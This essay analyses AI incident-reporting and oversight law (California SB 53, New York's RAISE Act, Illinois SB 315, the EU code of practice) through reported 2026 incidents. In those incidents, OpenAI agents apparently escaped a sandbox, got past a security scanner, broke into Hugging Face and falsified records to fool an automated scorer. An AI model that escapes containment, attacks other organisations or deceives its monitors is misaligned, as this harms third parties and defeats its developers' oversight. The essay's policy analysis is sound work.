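On 14 August, Anthropic published a 186-page report on its safeguards and said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed those safeguards. Four days later, OpenAI announced its pause in training. Axios considered this a reversal because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public.

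Anthropic's claim depends on people following the safeguards. Its own incidents show how that can fail, since a plan to test models offline does not work if someone leaves the connection open. By 1 September, Anthropic had itself temporarily paused some training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026). A company may pause because it finds that a safeguard is missing, so this does not refute the claim, but it suggests that good safeguards make pauses rarer rather than unnecessary.

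OpenAI and Anthropic differ most clearly in how they check a model. OpenAI ran a replay test before returning the paused model to its staff, and in September it proposed structured safety documentation for each frontier training run. Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports, and METR has reviewed parts of them, including the August report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. An outside review gives the public a second opinion, which OpenAI did not offer for the replay test. But METR published its review of the August report on 20 October, about two months after the report, so it could not have influenced Anthropic's decisions in August.

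OpenAI has published more about its August monitoring system than METR has publicly reported about any one competitor's. The weeks of testing inside Anthropic are still valuable because someone outside the company tried to defeat its monitors. OpenAI has reported its own tests using recorded incidents and simulated attacks, but a company's own testers may share the blind spots of the people who designed the monitor.

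The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, found in its AI Safety Index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger levels, according to KQED. OpenAI's 30-minute rule fills only part of this gap, because it applies only to likely violations of a critical security boundary. A company could follow the rule and still develop a model that it once promised not to develop.

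Disclosure remained patchy across companies. Some of METR's 44 incidents came from companies' private reports of failures they had not announced. Mission Local reported that in September, Reuters tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. On 9 September, US Senator Blumenthal asked OpenAI for a list of every case in which its agents had escaped containment (Blumenthal, 2026). His letter quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company.

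### What state law requires for internal use

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so it applied to OpenAI throughout the episode. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

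The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires these developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally", and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI's May framework uses the same language about oversight. The law doesn't define extensive use, just as OpenAI's older framework doesn't define "large-scale".

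California law requires a developer to publish a report on a new model when it deploys the model, but "deploy" means making it available to a third party. OpenAI could therefore use the paused model internally without publishing a report on it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so the state may know about an assessment of the paused model that the public cannot see.

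Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warned that a duty to report assessments can backfire if the law sets no minimum standard for them, because a company can then assess less to reduce what it has to report. The duty to follow a published framework offers some protection, but each company writes its own. OpenAI's framework covers internal use only "in some cases", which gives the company considerable control over its obligation.

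New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar. New York requires the same kind of framework and defines catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that large developers in Illinois must submit confidential risk assessments every three months, or on another agreed schedule. Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring annual outside audits from 2028. Neither law was in force when OpenAI's models misbehaved. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), five days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

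All three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and they define it identically. It can be any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law reserves this term for a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
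- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The European Union has a separate code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is a voluntary way to comply with its AI Act. The deadlines differ considerably:

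| Rules | Status in July 2026 | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | The governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours after the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief |
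| EU code of practice | Available to companies, with enforcement due from 2 August 2026 | The EU's AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

In California and Illinois, an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours, and the report then goes to an authority that can respond, such as the police.

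### Whether OpenAI had to report the paused model

The paused model injured nobody, so only the definition's clause on deception could apply. OpenAI has not said how much computing power it used to train the model. If training took fewer than 10^26 operations, California encouraged a report but did not require one.

The GitHub incident does not fit the clause well. The model got out of its sandbox, which was one of OpenAI's controls, but it then published its work where anyone could read it. The incident with the private solutions fits a little better. The model got past a security scanner, and a lawyer could argue that this was a deceptive technique even though the model openly described its plan to the user.

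OpenAI could not have relied on the exception for evaluations in either case. The exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed the speedrun test to measure research ability.

The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is much harder to meet, because the law requires a foreseeable and material risk of dozens of deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. A model that can leave its sandbox has one of the abilities it would need to cause a catastrophe, and the law lists "evading the control of its frontier developer" as one of the routes to catastrophe. But a leaked training trick and an attempt to copy answers are weak evidence of such a risk, so OpenAI almost certainly did not have to report the paused model to California.

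If California had required a report, it would have been due in late May, because OpenAI noticed the pull request soon after it appeared. The state would have known about the problem more than seven weeks before the public did. But it would have learned little, because its form covers only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing the incident, and whether it involved internal use.

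### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

The Hugging Face breach is a closer case. In July, Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI "arguably" had no legal duty to report it. They thought each part of the clause on deception was uncertain, including whether the agents had deceived their developer.

The evidence on that point grew stronger in August, when Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that agents had falsified some records to fool the automated scorer. If the scorer counts as one of OpenAI's controls, the agents used deception to subvert it. OpenAI could reply that the agents showed little sign of wanting to deceive people.

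News reports have tended to overstate the exception for evaluations. KQED wrote that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local wrote that it covers only incidents outside an evaluation. The law's text exempts only behavior that an evaluation is designed to elicit. OpenAI designed ExploitGym to elicit attacks on assigned programs, not break-ins at another company or falsified records, so the exception probably does not apply.

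Catastrophic risk is again the main obstacle. Arnold and Llerena considered the breach too remote from mass injury or enormous damage, because it hurt nobody and caused limited financial harm. But the clause requires increased risk, not actual harm, and the law lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, like the one about 700 agents carried out, as a possible cause of catastrophe. A regulator could reasonably conclude that agents able to do this would also be more likely to cause a billion dollars in damage to a less fortunate target.

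California's regulator disagreed. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. His statement is the best available guide to how the state applies its law, but it came 16 days before the findings about falsified records. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack. Whether the breach was reportable therefore remains open, although OpenAI can cite the agency's answer in its defense.

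The deadline would have depended on when OpenAI discovered the incident. If that was 20 July, when it had evidence linking its agents to the breach, California's 15-day limit would have ended on 4 August. OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July, within both that limit and the 72-hour limit that New York and Illinois will impose.

The report would have been much more useful if the reporting clock had started earlier. If a law had given OpenAI 72 hours to report what its responders discovered on 27 June, the report would have been due on 30 June, eleven days before agents got into Hugging Face. But under the laws' definition of an incident, those early signs are even harder to classify as reportable than the breach itself, and a shorter deadline does not help if the duty to report begins only after serious harm.

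### The European code

The EU's rules cover internal use more extensively. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits companies that adopt the code to managing systemic risk throughout a model's life, including development before it goes on the market. Their safety frameworks must cover models still in development and models used only internally, as well as those on the market. Companies also commit to running lighter evaluations at chosen points during development. These points can depend on who has access to the model or what tools it has. Companies must also do a full risk assessment before release.

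The code fits the paused model reasonably well because OpenAI was preparing it for release, but that alone did not oblige OpenAI to report the model's misbehavior. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the kinds of serious incident the code covers, such as disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to someone's health, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds serious cybersecurity breaches. A pull request with a training trick is not one of these incidents. The attempt to get private solutions might count as a security breach, but hardly a serious one.

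The Hugging Face breach probably qualifies as a serious cybersecurity breach, because agents broke into another company's production systems and took private code. Five days from 20 July would have given OpenAI until 25 July to inform the AI Office. There is some doubt because OpenAI never intended to put IM1 on the market, and the AI Act is mainly about models on the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, also powered some of the agents, so it is harder to argue that the breach involved only a research prototype.

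Even so, the Commission could have done little about a missing report in July. The Commission's powers to request information, demand access to a model or recall one were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies may also comply with the AI Act by means other than the code. KQED reported that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the breach, but it is unclear whether those authorities included the AI Office.

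act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* highlights two useful features of the European approach. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company has less reason to delay while its lawyers argue about blame. Companies are also expected to keep relevant records before anything serious happens, because those records are easily lost. In early July, OpenAI erased the agents' message board while rebuilding the service that hosted it.

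### Proposals to widen reporting

Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report unexpected behavior, dangerous capabilities and security failures, even if nobody was harmed. They argued that existing laws require a developer to establish whether a model was deceptive and how much risk it posed before the duty to report applies, when often it cannot tell until someone has investigated. Their approach would probably have required OpenAI to report the paused model's breakout as a sandbox failure.

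The main objection is that agencies could receive more reports than they can use. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to collect a report on every security incident at an AI developer. Arnold and Llerena would keep ordinary reports short, collect many of them periodically, and let a company send a simple notice while still handling an emergency. This seems workable, since the state would have learned from even a brief notice on 27 June that something was wrong.

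In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company proposed that developers monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach meets that description. The GitHub leak does not, because the only confidential information involved was OpenAI's own. The attempt to retrieve private solutions might meet it, depending on who owned the testing system.

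Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to many policymakers. But a definition that depends on harm to another organization would leave out most of what can go wrong during internal use, such as an agent sabotaging OpenAI's research or altering its safeguards. The legislative session was also nearly over, so it was unclear whether the change could pass in time.

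### Independent investigations

With better reporting, a government would learn that an incident had happened, but not necessarily why. On 28 July, METR proposed that AI companies log every such incident and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work.

METR wanted an investigation to establish first what the agents did, which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the cause, such as a training run that had rewarded similar behavior, and judge whether the developer's planned fix would address it.

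Such an investigation would require far more access than companies normally give. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behavior disappears. OpenAI gave METR's investigators much less access in August.

Investigators need this access partly because a bad action can have more than one explanation. The paused model's pull request, for example, would have looked the same whether the model had forgotten its instructions or overridden them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that researchers who have looked closely at alarming behavior have mostly found benign reasons for it.

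Readers of the August investigation objected that a company should not control an inquiry into its own conduct. One wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes, has to an airline. Arnold and Llerena, quoted in Common Dreams, likewise called for a federal body with the power to compel documents and testimony. They said no existing agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the breach.

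Political pressure has had little effect. According to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, Blumenthal gave OpenAI until 24 September to answer his questions, and Senator Josh Hawley sent chief executive Sam Altman 16 more, due by 1 October. Mission Local reported that members of Congress had demanded key records "to little avail".

There are also reasonable objections to compulsory investigations. Training data and chains of thought are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Letting outsiders run a model that has just broken out of a sandbox creates another place it could escape from. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a developer may want to resume work much sooner.

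Confidentiality looks like the easiest of these problems to solve. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, gives auditors access to unredacted material but lets a developer restrict their notes and require them to work on its premises. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result. Incident investigators could work under the same conditions. They could also publish basic facts early and investigate the causes later, as METR suggested.

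An annual audit cannot replace an investigation. The Illinois auditors will check whether a developer has followed the law and its own framework. If the framework has no rule about when to stop a misbehaving agent, the developer can let one keep running and still pass the audit.

### Government power to stop a model

The Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt AI models, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. In a separate bill, six House members from both parties proposed that independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department audit the security of the most powerful models.

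The case for such a power is that companies are poor judges of when to stop. Rep. Ted Lieu's office noted in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) that a person who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony. OpenAI's on-call staff had let the run continue two weeks before the attack. Competition also makes restraint harder. A Google DeepMind employee told Business Insider that only the leading companies can afford to slow down, and doubted that xAI, a competitor, would do so voluntarily.

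California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to maintain a kill switch and undergo annual audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law focused on only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He also concedes that anyone can already download many capable models and that no government order could stop all the copies.

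Another objection is that stopping the most advanced developers could weaken defenses against everyone else. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argued that people will need better models to defend against attacks by freely available ones. He still wants a national law that includes a way to pause development. The two positions are compatible if the government can stop a particular model or training run without stopping a company's defensive work.

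An order to stop also depends on the developer knowing where its models are running. OpenAI had trouble finding every version of IM1 in use, and a government would have known even less. It could not have used a kill switch on 27 June, because no law required OpenAI to tell anyone what its staff had found that day.
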